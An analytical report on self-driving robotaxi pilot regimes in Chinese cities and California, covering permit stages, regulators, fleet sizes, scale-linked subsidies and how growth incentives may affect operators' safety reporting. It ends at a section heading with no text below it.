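# Deployment incentives and safety reporting in self-driving car pilots in Chinese cities and California

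## Pilot regimes and who oversees them

A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself. In late 2026, a handful of companies run thousands of them, mainly in the United States and China. In California and in Chinese cities, they operate under a pilot regime, the rules under which an authority lets a limited number of self-driving vehicles use public roads before general approval. The authority grants permission in stages, called the permit ladder, from testing with a trained person at the wheel to paid rides with nobody in the driver's seat.

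When a company applies to put 1,000 self-driving cars on a city's streets, the authority wants to know what is wrong with the cars, preferably before they are all deployed, but the company holds most of the evidence. Analysts treat 1,000 cars as the point where a fleet moves from proving the technology to offering a routine service, according to Wang (2026), in *Major autonomous driving players surpass 1,000-unit robotaxi fleet*. A frank report may keep the company from advancing to the next stage, while growth brings subsidies from Chinese cities, and fares and investment in California. Anyone who designs or audits a pilot has to consider whether those rewards change what a company reports.

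### How a robotaxi works

A robotaxi's driving system consists of sensors (cameras, radar and usually lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses), computers that work out what is on the road and where to go, and actuators that steer and brake. Its maker designs it for certain roads, speeds, weather and hours, which engineers call the operational design domain. In testing, a safety driver in the car watches the system and takes over when needed. In driverless operation there is no safety driver, though staff are usually available from a control room. A remote assistant advises a car that still drives itself, for example by confirming that it may pass a parked lorry, while a remote driver can drive it from a distance. Shanghai's industry commission made this distinction less clear in a 2021 draft, 上海市经信委's *上海市智能网联汽车测试与示范实施办法*, under which an operator in a passenger seat or at a remote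 desk takes control whenever the car signals for a takeover. The Chinese industry ministry's 2026 proposal for a national safety standard was stricter. According to the law firm Sidley's *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation*, remote staff could help after a collision or malfunction, or with a passenger's request, but the ministry wanted to limit their part in the driving itself.

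The company keeps the records of this monitoring, as cities require. In Shantou, 汕头市人民政府's *道路测试与示范应用主体、驾驶人及车辆相关要求* requires applicants to be able to monitor their cars live and to record, analyse and replay events. Hangzhou's *杭州市智能网联车辆创新应用管理实施办法* calls for a remote platform with video monitoring, anomaly warnings and storage of driving data.

Part of the record does reach the authority. The Shanghai draft provided for a device in each car that sends its position, speed and acceleration, and the state of the driver and the driving system, to a supervision platform in real time. Shenzhen's transport bureau (深圳市交通运输局) planned, in its *深圳市智能网联汽车道路测试与示范应用管理实施细则（修订征求意见稿）*, to handle applications, approvals and supervision on a government platform. An official can see from a feed like Shanghai's that a car stopped in the road, but may well have to ask the company why.

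### The authorities in California

California divides oversight by subject, and the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides which companies may run self-driving cars on public roads. Under rules it finalised on 28 April 2026, a company needs separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and commercial deployment, in that order, according to the law firm Covington. The company must now also submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. DMV staff judge the substance of the argument and may bring in outside technical help. They can revoke a permit if the cars pose an "unreasonable risk", which the rules do not define, so their decisions depend a good deal on how they interpret the company's submissions.

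The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) sets its own requirements for companies that run robotaxis, so a DMV permit to drive does not by itself allow a company to run a robotaxi service. The DMV's new rules did not change the CPUC's requirements.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, regulates vehicles as products nationwide. Manufacturers must send it crash reports under a standing order, report safety defects to it and meet its vehicle standards. They certify their own vehicles and do not need NHTSA's approval before a model reaches the road, whereas in China, according to Sidley, an authority must first review and approve each new model. For nearly a decade NHTSA has also invited companies to submit safety self-assessments. Submission is voluntary, no permit depends on it, and the agency neither approves nor comments on the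 assessments. According to Covington, companies have tended to send high-level descriptions of their products.

California's city governments have little say over self-driving cars because the state controls the permits. Since July 2026, a police officer who sees a self-driving car break a traffic rule can issue a notice, which the manufacturer has to answer within 72 hours. Local officials can also declare an emergency zone, and a company then has two minutes to direct its fleet out of it. The state rules may change. The California Teamsters union has promised to sue, state and federal politicians have promised to undo the rules, and the law firm Covington thinks some of the design requirements may fall under NHTSA's authority.

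### The authorities in China

In 2021, China's ministries of industry, public security and transport jointly issued national trial rules for testing and demonstrating "intelligent connected vehicles", the official term that covers self-driving cars. Cities and districts issue the permits under their own local rules. Shenzhen passed the first full set of city regulations in 2022, and more than 50 cities have followed with theirs, as An reported in *Over 50 Chinese Cities Issue Self-Driving, Intelligent Connected Vehicle Rules*.

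Xiamen, on the south-east coast, divides oversight among several agencies in its draft 2026 rules, 厦门市工信局's *厦门市智能网联汽车道路测试、示范应用、示范运营实施细则（2026年版）（征求意见稿）*. The industry bureau coordinates the work and checks each vehicle's approval status. The transport bureau oversees demonstration operation, the stage in which pilot vehicles carry passengers or goods as a transport service, often for a fare. The traffic police issue temporary number plates, compile traffic data and deal with crashes. Other cities delegate more of the work to lower levels of government. In Hangzhou, the district and county governments do the daily supervision, so an auditor there may need to start with a district office.

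China's national oversight is expanding. The central government describes a sequence from road tests and demonstrations to pilots for approving products, then pilots for allowing those products on the road. By October 2026 authorities had issued more than 20,000 test licences and opened 57,000 km of roads for testing, according to *制度适配提速 智能网联汽车迎治理升级* (2026), a report from an industry conference by the financial newspaper 证券时报. The State Administration for Market Regulation, which handles product quality, is revising the vehicle recall rules, making it China's closest equivalent to NHTSA's defect investigators.

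China had no mandatory national safety standard for automated driving systems until 2026. The new standard, GB 44721-2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to 北京青年报's *自动驾驶系统研发验证过程中须开展道路试验* (2026), a driving system will have to be at least as safe as a competent and attentive human driver, and independent laboratories will run confirmatory tests on tracks, on roads and in simulation. These tests would give Chinese officials evidence that the operator does not control, though they cover the product and not the daily running of a fleet.

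On 25 November 2026 the state news agency Xinhua reported that the ministries had also issued a new version of the 2021 rules that simplifies test approval and sets more detailed duties on data retention, crash handling and remote monitoring. The one-paragraph dispatch, in 焦作网's *国内智能网联汽车道路测试管理细则更新 加快 L3 级自动驾驶试点落地*, gives no starting date. City rules are still based on the 2021 text until the cities rewrite them.

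### Sponsors who supervise

California and the Chinese cities both move companies through pilots in stages and rely on what the companies report, but they differ in the position of the official who reads the reports. Chinese city governments are often both sponsor and supervisor, and their written rules give them both roles. Shanghai's 2021 order, 上海市人民政府's *上海市智能网联汽车测试与应用管理办法* (2021), has the industry department lead the work on self-driving vehicles and also draw up the industry's development plan. The first article of Suzhou's rules, 苏州市工信局's *苏州市智能网联汽车道路测试与示范应用管理实施细则（试行）* (2022), covers in one sentence both support for companies that want to test at scale and explore commercial service, and control of the risks. Some cities also set numerical targets. Shanghai has announced a 2027 target of more than 6 million passenger trips in highly automated vehicles, Wang reported.

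The industry ministry is in the same position. In September 2026, it and eight other departments published a plan to have self-driving cars in use at scale by 2030. At the press conference, one of the ministry's directors promised stronger safety supervision and said that safety would always come first (reported by 崔 (2026) in *工信部：稳妥推进智能网联汽车生产准入和上路通行试点*).

A double mandate on paper does not prove that any bureau goes easy on a company. The traffic police, who handle the crashes, have no industry plan to fulfil, even if they sit on the same joint committees. Wuhan's enthusiasm for robotaxis also did not get Baidu's Apollo Go service quickly back to normal after a fleet outage in March 2026. In November, local officials were still describing road tests ahead of a phased return to paid rides. The concern is how an official with a trip target handles a report that would slow the trips down,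 before a problem becomes as public as the outage. There is little direct evidence on this. Sidley mentions allegations that Chinese authorities censored reports of deadly crashes involving autonomous vehicles, but names no case.

In California the sponsors are mostly private, and the DMV can turn a company down without missing a trip target. It still relies on the company's documents, however. Chinese cities and California also differ in their courts, press and product law, so a difference in reporting would not by itself show that the sponsor's role caused it.

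### Fleet sizes in late 2026

The largest operator is Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet. Waymo does not disclose its exact fleet size, but the blogger Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, put it at about 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in October. In September, Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, reported Bloomberg estimates of more than 1,200 vehicles in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles, so roughly half of the fleet operates in California. In October, Waymo also announced nearly 250 more square miles of service area across five places, including Los Angeles, San Diego and the Bay Area (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

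The Chinese companies Pony.ai (小马智行) and WeRide (文远知行) publish their robotaxi counts because they are publicly traded. Pony.ai gave its total in *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), and WeRide gave its total in *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). Both fleets more than doubled within the year, from the 1,159 and 1,023 robotaxis that Pony.ai and WeRide, respectively, had reported in February.

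| Operator | Robotaxis | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | about 4,000 to 4,500 | October 2026 | Herger's figure; none from Waymo |
| Pony.ai | 2,768 (target for the end of 2026: 3,500) | 30 September 2026 | Company count, 小马智行 |
| WeRide | over 2,300, about 600 of them in the Middle East | 31 October 2026 | Company count, 文远知行 |
| Baidu Apollo Go | no figure | | Baidu gives cities and distance instead |

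Baidu reported in its third-quarter 2026 results that Apollo Go was in 30 cities and had driven more than 390 million km autonomously by the end of October. It also reported that driverless orders in Shenzhen grew about 170% over the previous quarter. The Chinese business site 虎嗅 pointed out in *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026) that without the number of cars or the orders per car, outsiders cannot tell whether the cars got busier or Baidu added more of them.

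### What to watch in a pilot

Baidu wrote that figure for investors rather than for a safety report, but safety reports can be vague in the same way. Disclosure quality is how complete, timely, specific, comparable and checkable a company's safety reports are. For example, a used-car seller who says the car "had some work on the brakes" has truthfully disclosed the repair, but the buyer can check it only if the seller also hands over the garage's invoice, with the date, mileage, part and phone number.

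The faults that matter most to an authority are often ones that nobody has noticed yet. A latent failure is a fault already present in a system or its support that has not yet caused visible harm. For robotaxis, that support includes data links and control rooms. On 31 March 2026, 80 to 100 Apollo Go cars stopped on Wuhan's main roads because they lost their connection to the cloud platform, according to 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026). The cars presumably had the same weakness on the days before, when the connection held.

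A pilot regime can then do well or badly on three outcomes:

- **Disclosure:** whether the company's reports have the quality just described, above all when the news is bad.
- **Timing of driver removal:** whether the safety driver leaves the car once the evidence supports it, or once the business plan calls for it.
- **Early detection:** whether somebody finds a latent failure while the fleet is small enough for the failure to be cheap.

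Each time a safety driver takes over, it creates a record of a moment when the system may have needed help. Pilots without a driver don't produce these records. But a driver can also hide a fault. If a car lost its cloud connection, a driver could have kept it moving, and the incident might have been logged as a brief takeover or not at all.

No published study appears to measure whether subsidies or fares shift any of the three. The rules, the fleet counts and some of the failures are documented. It is plausible that rewarding growth leads to less detailed reports, but this is an inference and needs support from the details of who gets paid for what.

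## Working out what an operator gains by growing

Chinese cities publish many of the rewards they offer to self-driving companies, so an auditor can draw up a list before questioning any company. The list should start with scale-linked support, meaning public money or privileges that grow with the number of vehicles, distance driven or trips served. Private gains from growth, such as fares and investment, come next. For each public reward, the auditor needs to know the trigger, cap, recipient and conditions, and whether the document offering it is a draft, in force or out of date.

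The trigger determines what one more car is worth to the company. A payment per vehicle or per kilometre adds the same amount each time until it reaches its cap. A threshold payment adds nothing until the fleet reaches a set size, then pays out in full. Permission to serve a larger area brings no money directly but lets more people book a ride. The amounts below are in yuan (RMB), and RMB 1 million was worth about $145,000 in April 2026.

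### Guangzhou's draft and final plan

Guangzhou, where WeRide is based, first circulated a draft for comment, *关于促进汽车产业加快发展的意见（征求意见稿）*, which proposed a target of 10,000 self-driving vehicles in commercial operation by 2027 and several payments for reaching scale. The city government issued the final plan on 14 June 2025, valid for three years. A hydrogen-industry news site reposted the full text under a headline about the plan's fuel-cell subsidies, as 广州市人民政府's *广州:建设氢燃料电池汽车示范区,前5000辆购买方补贴不超4万元/台* (2025).

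Some of the payments depend on the level of automation. A Level 4 vehicle can drive itself in most circumstances, while a Level 3 vehicle still needs a person to take over on request.

| | Draft | Final plan |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving vehicles in commercial operation by 2027 | 10,000 | No figure |
| Opening the whole city to commercial service | By 2027 | Gradual, no date |
| Refund of closed-course and certification test costs | 30%, up to RMB 200,000 per vehicle | The same |
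| Reward for each approved model at Level 3 or above | RMB 10 million | None |
| Reward for each self-driving model that reaches 1,000 vehicles | Up to RMB 30 million, based on sales of Level 4 vehicles | Up to RMB 50 million in tiers, based on vehicles in use |

The missing target is weak evidence that Guangzhou became more cautious about robotaxis, because the city also removed its targets for total car output and electric-car output. The final plan increased the 1,000-vehicle reward and requires the cars to be in use, whereas under the draft a manufacturer could have qualified by selling 1,000 cars, whether or not the buyers ran them.

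The draft named the manufacturer as the recipient, but the final plan doesn't name a recipient. A company like Pony.ai, which develops its robotaxis with carmakers, therefore can't tell from the plan whether it or the carmaker would be the recipient. The published text also leaves out the size of each tier, the date of the count, whether cars in other cities qualify and whether a suspended car still counts as in use. An auditor would have to get these details from the city's industry bureau.

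Guangzhou counts each model separately. On 16 November 2026, Pony.ai and Toyota started pilot service there with a new robotaxi based on Toyota's bZ4X, according to Gasgoo's *Pony.ai Launches 7th-Gen bZ4X Robotaxi Pilot Operations in Guangzhou* (2026). Pony.ai's other models do not count towards the new one's 1,000, so the reward encourages operators to run fleets of identical cars, which may share the same faults.

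Two purchasing rewards in the final plan also grow with the fleet. A carmaker or self-driving company that buys more than 500 sets of an innovative component can claim up to 30% of the cost, capped at RMB 30 million a year, for two years running. A project on the city's list of approved uses for connected vehicles can receive up to 30% of the price of its vehicles, equipment and software, capped at RMB 10 million. The city was still adding to that list in July 2026, according to 南方日报's *广州发布第三批智能网联汽车（车联网）示范应用场景目录* (2026).

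The largest payments in the plan go to factories. A manufacturer that opens a new electric-car production line and builds 100,000 vehicles within three years can claim up to RMB 500 million a year, whether or not the cars drive themselves. For some research and component projects, Guangzhou can take a stake of up to 30% instead of giving a grant, so the city would gain when those projects grow.

Few companies are likely to collect the maximum test refund. The city refunds 30% of eligible test spending, up to RMB 200,000 per vehicle, so a company reaches the cap when it spends about RMB 667,000 on one vehicle. If it did this for 500 cars, the city would refund RMB 100 million, the most it could pay for a fleet of that size, and the company would pay the remaining RMB 233 million. But certification tests cover a whole model, so a company has little reason to spend RMB 667,000 on track tests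 for each of 500 near-identical cars.

### Why a threshold pulls hardest just below it

Suppose a company has 500 cars of one model in use and Guangzhou pays the full RMB 50 million when it reaches 1,000. The payment is then worth RMB 100,000 for each car the company still has to add. This rises to RMB 500,000 per car once it has 900 cars, and RMB 5 million once it has 990.

More generally, let *R* be the payment, *T* the threshold, *n* the current fleet and *c* the cost to the company of adding a car sooner than it otherwise would. The company gains by rushing to the threshold if *R* > (*T* − *n*) × *c*. As *n* approaches *T*, the total cost falls towards zero while the payment stays the same. After the company passes the threshold, the payment gives it no reason to add more cars until the next tier. Guangzhou's tiers probably weaken this effect by splitting one large payment into several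 smaller ones, but how much depends on the amounts, which are not in the plan.

The same calculation applies when a company considers taking cars off the road. A company with 1,020 cars in use that withdraws 50 to check a fault drops to 970, and could lose the payment if the city counts cars that week. With 700 or 1,500 cars in use, it would lose only the fares from the 50 withdrawn cars.

Guangzhou's threshold also coincides with a commercial one. A Pony.ai vice-president said in 2024 that the company would break even on its operations once it had more than 1,000 robotaxis in one city (Li, 2024, *Robotaxis*). Control rooms, depots and maps cost much the same for 300 cars as for 600, so each extra car spreads those costs further. A company with 900 cars of one model in Guangzhou would have both reasons to reach 1,000.

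### Beijing's payment per kilometre

Under its ten measures of 2024, Beijing E-Town, a development zone in the capital, pays companies RMB 6 for each kilometre of testing in public services such as passenger transport, deliveries and street cleaning, up to RMB 3 million per company a year, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing to Speed up Expansion of Autonomous Driving Demonstration Zone* (2024). Companies could still claim in July and August 2026 for the distance they drove in 2025, under the zone's claim guide, *2026年智能网联汽车公共服务领域示范应用奖励办事指南*.

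A company reaches the cap at 500,000 km and earns no subsidy for further driving. Li reported that Pony.ai had nearly 100 robotaxis in E-Town in 2024. A fleet of that size reaches the cap once each car has driven about 5,000 km, or about 14 km a day over a year. The subsidy can therefore matter to a company with a handful of cars, but it gives a large operator almost no reason to drive more.

To claim E-Town's money, a company must have its cars send their operating data to the zone's supervision platform, and must submit test and application data every quarter. It cannot claim if it had a major safety accident during the year, or a "major public-opinion incident", which the guide does not define. The risk of losing money over bad publicity gives a company a reason to keep an incident quiet. The office that receives the quarterly data also reviews the claims and proposes the amounts, so the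 same body is again both sponsor and supervisor.

The zone's research payments do not depend on fleet size, and several are larger than the mileage payment. They include up to RMB 20 million a year per company in vouchers for computing power and up to RMB 10 million per project for key technologies. Under separate guides for innovation platforms and standards, national research platforms that take on major state projects can get up to RMB 20 million a year, and companies that lead the writing of technical standards can get up to RMB 2 million. Applicants for these two payments need a clean record of penalties and crimes, but an accident does not disqualify them.

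### Shenzhen's districts and other cities

In Shenzhen, the Pingshan district's measures, *深圳市坪山区关于加快智能网联汽车产业发展的若干措施*, took effect on 8 January 2024 for three years. Under these measures, operating mileage is one of several factors in payments to companies that run connected-road infrastructure, the roadside equipment that exchanges data with vehicles. The measures do not pay robotaxi operators for their own mileage. An operator that is new to the district and does at least RMB 20 million of business in its first year can receive a one-time payment of up to RMB 1 million. Most of the other payments reward companies for moving to Pingshan, investing, renting space or buying from local suppliers.

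Pingshan also negotiates support for important companies case by case. An auditor who reads only the published measures could miss the largest payments, so auditors should also ask the district and the company for any individual agreement.

Longgang, another Shenzhen district, published a draft in 2025, *深圳市龙岗区关于支持智能网联汽车产业高质量发展若干措施（征求意见稿）*. It offered to cover part of the operating costs of companies running small driverless delivery vehicles, up to a total of RMB 500,000 per company. It encouraged commercial operation of self-driving passenger cars but offered no money for it, though companies could claim up to RMB 1 million towards test costs.

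Suzhou pays leading companies and research institutes 10% of their research and development spending for three years, up to RMB 30 million, according to Suzhou Bureau of Commerce's *Suzhou unveils policies to support intelligent IoV industry* (2024). The amount does not depend on how many cars a company runs. Chongqing's plan for 2022 to 2025, 重庆市人民政府办公厅's *重庆市自动驾驶和车联网创新应用行动计划（2022—2025年）* (2022), called for robotaxi services to expand but contained no payment per vehicle or per kilometre, though the city's districts may have offered such payments.

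Wuhan is harder to assess. In 2020 its economic development zone prepared 16 measures for research, testing and demonstration, with awards of up to RMB 200 million, according to China Daily's *WHDZ incentivizes development of intelligent connected vehicles* (2020). Neither Wuhan nor Hefei appears to advertise a payment per kilometre, though a district or an individual agreement could provide one.

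The public rewards that do rise with a fleet's size or use are therefore fairly few:

| Reward | Trigger | Cap | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guangzhou test refund | Per vehicle | RMB 200,000 per vehicle | Testing |
| Guangzhou model reward | Threshold of 1,000 vehicles in use | RMB 50 million per model | Operation at scale |
| Guangzhou component reward | Threshold of 500 sets, then share of cost | RMB 30 million per company a year | Purchases |
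| Guangzhou approved-use projects | Share of purchase price | RMB 10 million per project | Purchases |
| Beijing E-Town mileage payment | Per kilometre | RMB 3 million per company a year | Operation |
| Pingshan newcomer grant | Threshold of RMB 20 million in the first year | RMB 1 million, once | Moving to the district |
| Longgang delivery payment (draft) | Share of operating cost | RMB 500,000 per company in total | Delivery operation |

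### Access to a larger area

A city can also reward a company without spending anything, by letting it serve more streets. In October 2026, XPeng received permission to run robotaxi demonstration operations throughout Guangzhou (Monika, 2026, *XPENG receives approval for citywide L4 Robotaxi demonstration operations in Guangzhou*). The licence lets XPeng carry paying passengers and counts as the last major test before approval for full commercial service, according to *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (China Economic Review, 2026).

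A robotaxi company can only serve trips that start and end inside its area. If people travelled at random between all parts of a city, a company covering half of it could serve only a quarter of the trips, and opening the other half would quadruple its possible trips. Most real trips are short, so the true gain is smaller, but possible trips still tend to grow faster than the area. Citywide access may therefore be worth more to an operator than any of the mileage payments above. No city publishes a price for it, so an auditor has to estimate its value from the company's fares before and after an earlier expansion.

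### Fares and the cost of a suspension

Pony.ai has published the most useful figure for the value of a working car. *China's Robotaxi Sector Advances Commercialization as Key Players Hit New Milestones* (Luo, 2026) reports that by 22 March 2026 the company's Shenzhen robotaxis had reached a record average of RMB 394 in daily "net income" per vehicle, with about 25 orders a day. This is probably revenue after discounts and refunds, not profit, because it works out at about RMB 16 per order, which is plausible as a fare but very high as a profit on a fare. The Shenzhen cars had also only begun to cover their operating costs in February.

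If an authority suspends 1,000 such cars for 90 days, the company loses about RMB 35 million ($5 million) in revenue (394 × 1,000 × 90). This is nearly a third of the RMB 116 million that Pony.ai's robotaxi business brought in during 2025. The company would lose less profit than revenue, because parked cars need less charging and cleaning, although it would still pay for vehicles, depots and most of its staff. Shenzhen's figure was also a record, so the estimate would be lower for an average month.

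A suspension may last longer than 90 days. Apollo Go's break from paid rides in Wuhan had lasted more than seven months by November 2026. Over 210 days, 1,000 cars earning the Shenzhen figure would lose about RMB 83 million in fares. A company in Guangzhou could also miss the model reward if the city did not count suspended cars. That reward is at most RMB 50 million, or about four months of fares from 1,000 cars. E-Town's maximum reward is RMB 3 million, or about a week of those fares.

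Some companies expand even though fares don't cover their costs. The brokerage Haitong International estimated in 2024 that Apollo Go lost almost $11,000 a year on each car in Wuhan, and that a cheaper driverless model could turn this into a profit of nearly $16,000, Li reported. A company in that position increases its losses this year by adding cars, presumably to lower its cost per car later and to persuade investors that it can.

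### Investors

Pony.ai raised more than $1.4 billion between 2017 and 2024, and investors valued it at $8.5 billion in October 2023, according to Li. One percent of that valuation is $85 million, nearly twelve times the most that Guangzhou now pays for reaching 1,000 cars of a model. If investors judge the company largely by the size of its fleet, they reward growth far more than the city does.

Operators also set their own targets in public. To meet its target for the end of 2026, Pony.ai had to add 732 robotaxis in the last three months of the year, or about eight a day. It would lose no subsidy if it missed the target, but shareholders would see the shortfall in the next results. According to Luo, XPeng's chairman told investors to expect passenger pilots in the second half of 2026 and fully driverless service by early 2027.

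Competition adds to the pressure to expand. Lu (2026), in *Didi, T3 Go, and CaoCao Mobility Race to Scale China Robotaxi Services*, reported that all three ride-hailing companies are expanding their robotaxi businesses, and that one analyst expects robotaxi operating costs per kilometre to be 50% to 80% below those of ordinary ride-hailing. Savings that large could let a company that expands early set prices that late arrivals would struggle to match.

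### California

Operators in California may also receive public money for running cars. An auditor could look for anything like E-Town's payment per kilometre in city contracts, state grants and tax credits. Whether or not such payments turn up, the auditor should also count the private rewards of fares, investors' expectations and territory.

Fares are the simplest gain to work out. If each car earns $100 a day, suspending 1,000 cars for 90 days costs the company $9 million in revenue. The auditor can ask the operator for its actual daily figure and scale the total to match.

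Waymo's most important investor is Alphabet. Li reported that Waymo had about 700 cars across California, Arizona and Texas in September 2024. Herger estimated that the fleet was about six times as large by October 2026, when Waymo was planning to increase it fivefold. This published plan works much like Pony.ai's year-end target, except that Alphabet can choose to wait longer than a small company's shareholders can.

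Competition for territory also makes a suspension more damaging, because customers may get used to a rival's app while a company is off the road for a few months. Cruise, the robotaxi company backed by General Motors, resumed testing in April 2024 after one of its cars hit a pedestrian the year before. By that September, Waymo was the only American company collecting fares in driverless cars. If customers do form such habits, Waymo's October expansion is valuable partly because Waymo got there early.

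These private rewards have no cap and no written rule for what triggers them. A Chinese city's payment is easier to audit because an official can use the claim guide to calculate the distance at which the money stops.

### The case for public money

A supporter of subsidies could argue that they make companies safer by relieving pressure from investors. A company funded by private capital has to show growth before its money runs out, while a city can pay for work that brings in no passengers. Suzhou's research subsidy and E-Town's computing vouchers do not require companies to put more cars on the road. Guangzhou is setting up an investment fund for the industry with rules that tolerate normal investment losses.

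Public money can also make testing cheaper. After Guangzhou's refund, a company pays RMB 70,000 for an RMB 100,000 track test, so it may run tests it would otherwise skip. The city also pays up to 30% of new investment in testing and certification platforms, up to RMB 10 million each, which could give officials more evidence that doesn't come from the operators. In E-Town, the subsidy also produces regular data, since companies must report every quarter to receive it.

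The argument is strong for test refunds and research grants but weak for the 1,000-vehicle reward, because a company has to grow before it receives that money. The subsidies are also small compared with investor funding. Even the theoretical maximum of RMB 100 million in test refunds for 500 cars is about $15 million, roughly 1% of what Pony.ai had raised by 2024. Subsidies of this size may change which tests a company runs, but they are unlikely to make it independent of its investors. A company can also use its savings on testing to add cars, unless the city attaches conditions to the payment.

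## Comparing the steps from test permit to paid service

Companies gain access to more streets, and permission to drive them without a safety driver, by advancing through the permit stages. For each stage, an auditor needs to know what a company may do, what it must show first, who decides, and what can return it to an earlier stage.

### California's three driving permits

Under California's April 2026 rules, a company must test for at least 50,000 miles (about 80,000 km) with a safety driver and then another 50,000 without one before it can apply for commercial deployment, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). For lorries and other vehicles over 10,000 pounds, the minimum is 500,000 miles at each stage, or a million in total.

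The DMV can still refuse a company that reaches the minimum mileage. As Covington explained, the DMV must approve a "sufficient" testing application, but it decides what is sufficient. For deployment, it must also give public notice and conclude that the company's testing rules out an unreasonable risk.

The distance alone would not delay a well-funded company for long. Twenty test cars that each drive 125 miles a day cover 50,000 miles in 20 days, and five cars need 80 days. Whether 50,000 miles can prove much about safety is a separate question.

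A company with a permit needs DMV approval for any of seven kinds of change, including changes to the level of automation or the days of operation. According to Covington, each change adds mileage, safety-case and paperwork requirements.

Testing permits last two years. The California DMV kept that term after companies commented on its draft, as it explained in its *Final Statement of Reasons*. For driverless testing, the two years start again whenever the DMV approves a change to the operating conditions, so a company that expands every 18 months would never need an ordinary renewal. The DMV would still see new test data each time, but always alongside a request to expand.

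### What a company files as its safety case

Covington counted 14 areas that a safety case must address. The company files a "comprehensive description" of its safety case and explains how its evidence supports the argument, but it does not have to submit all the evidence. For example, a company could write that thousands of simulated pedestrian crossings support its claim about braking, and not submit the simulation results. The DMV's reason for not requiring the full evidence was that it may be highly technical and voluminous.

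The DMV also removed "completed" from its definition of a safety case because companies revise them throughout a system's life, and "compliance with" because no single safety standard covers automated driving. Each company therefore chooses its own standards and methods, and must name them. This is reasonable for a young technology, but it makes different companies' safety cases hard to compare.

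The DMV rejected companies' objection that it was asking for more than the industry's own definition of a safety case covers. In the section on lorries, however, it dropped a proposed requirement to list every route and local road, which companies said would be a burden as they grew. The DMV intends to rely on the description, regular data reports and its new power to request information about particular incidents.

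That last power is useful only after an incident. An auditor could test the safety case before one happens by choosing a few of its claims at random and asking whether anyone at the DMV, or a technical adviser it hired, has seen the evidence behind them.

### The CPUC's passenger permits

The CPUC has four permits for carrying passengers. In 2018 it created two pilot programmes, one with a safety driver and one without, in which companies carry passengers free of charge. The CPUC's *Decision Authorizing Deployment of Drivered and Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service* (2020) added two deployment programmes that allow fares, again with and without a driver.

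To charge for driverless rides, a company needs the DMV's deployment permit, insurance and a passenger safety plan. The plan covers how passengers find the right car, reach staff during a ride and get help if somebody threatens them. It must also work for disabled passengers. The CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) leaves the safety of the driving to the DMV.

The CPUC's commissioners vote on a company's first application for driverless fares. If the company later changes its service in a way that materially affects its plan, CPUC staff can approve the new plan. Waymo's first application took eight months, from December 2022 to August 2023. The company did not need a new application to expand into Los Angeles, the second-largest city in the United States. Staff approved that expansion in six weeks, although the commissioners had to confirm the decision after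 several parties asked for a review. Staff approved the expansion to San José in eight weeks.

The fourth request, to cover more of northern and southern California and add a new vehicle called the Ojai, took from January to August 2026. In May, CPUC staff asked Waymo for more information on how it keeps unaccompanied children out of its cars and protects riders during a large disruption.

San Diego's public transport agency protested that stalled Waymo cars could block its buses and trolleys, citing a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025. It also wanted local governments to have a say. CPUC staff ruled that road safety was the DMV's responsibility and that local control belonged in a separate rulemaking. The DMV had approved the expansion in November 2025, two months before Waymo's application opened the CPUC's protest period, so the protest could not influence that decision. A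 court challenge to Waymo's original permit also failed, according to Perkins Coie's *CPUC Did Not Abuse its Discretion*.

Some services that call themselves robotaxis are outside these programmes. In The Rideshare Guy's *How the CPUC Handles AV Permits, Data, and Enforcement*, CPUC official Pat Tsen discussed why the agency does not count Tesla's current service as an autonomous vehicle service. An auditor who counts only holders of these four permits would miss Tesla's service.

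### Changes to the passenger permits in 2026

In the CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), Commissioner Matthew Baker proposed in September 2026 to let companies in the driverless pilot, which cannot charge fares, serve airports. He would also require these companies, and those charging fares with a driver on board, to publish their operating areas, hours, road types, weather limits and speeds. The DMV already publishes most of this information for driverless permits. Companies that test with a driver may drive anywhere in the state, and the DMV lists only their names.

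Baker also proposed that a company should not have to repeat its "30-day attestation" when its operating area changes. The attestation is meant to ensure that a fleet gains road experience in California before it carries passengers. Los Angeles's transport department wanted companies to repeat it for new types of road, such as freeways. Waymo replied that a company already carrying passengers has that experience, and Baker agreed.

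On 8 December, Hale (2026) reported in *California Lets Robotaxi Services Serve Airports* that the CPUC had voted 5–0 to allow the airport rides, as long as the airport agrees. Hale wrote that the commission dropped its own approval step, whereas Baker's September text would have required CPUC staff to approve each airport in writing. The commissioners may have adopted the other changes in the same vote, so an auditor should work from the final decision.

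### The Chinese stages

China's national rules of 2021 cover two stages. In road testing, a company checks the driving system on public roads. In demonstration application, the cars carry people or goods on a trial basis. Local governments have added another stage, called demonstration operation.

Chongqing's rules, which Chongqing Daily (2022) printed in full, bar a company from charging during demonstration application but allow it to charge during demonstration operation. The company can use only roads where its cars have completed the previous stage. The city's industry department decides on the first two stages and its transport department on the third. A company needs a "prescribed mileage" to move up, but the rules give no figure. A testing institute that has tested a vehicle for the company may not review that vehicle for the government.

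Carmakers can also take a separate national route. Four ministries set it out in 2023 in *智能网联汽车准入和上路通行试点实施指南（试行）*, a guide to pilots for approving vehicle models and putting them on the road. The guide requires a safety officer in the driver's seat, so this route does not lead to driverless service.

Shenzhen's texts are the easiest to compare with California's because they give their thresholds in figures. Both texts below are drafts for public comment, so anyone using the figures should first check whether the city and the district adopted them. Shenzhen's transport bureau circulated revised rules for testing and demonstration in 2025, to replace the 2022 rules. Longhua district followed in 2026 with *深圳市龙华区智能网联汽车商业化运营试点管理办法（试行）（征求意见稿）*, which covers paid service.

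### Shenzhen's draft thresholds

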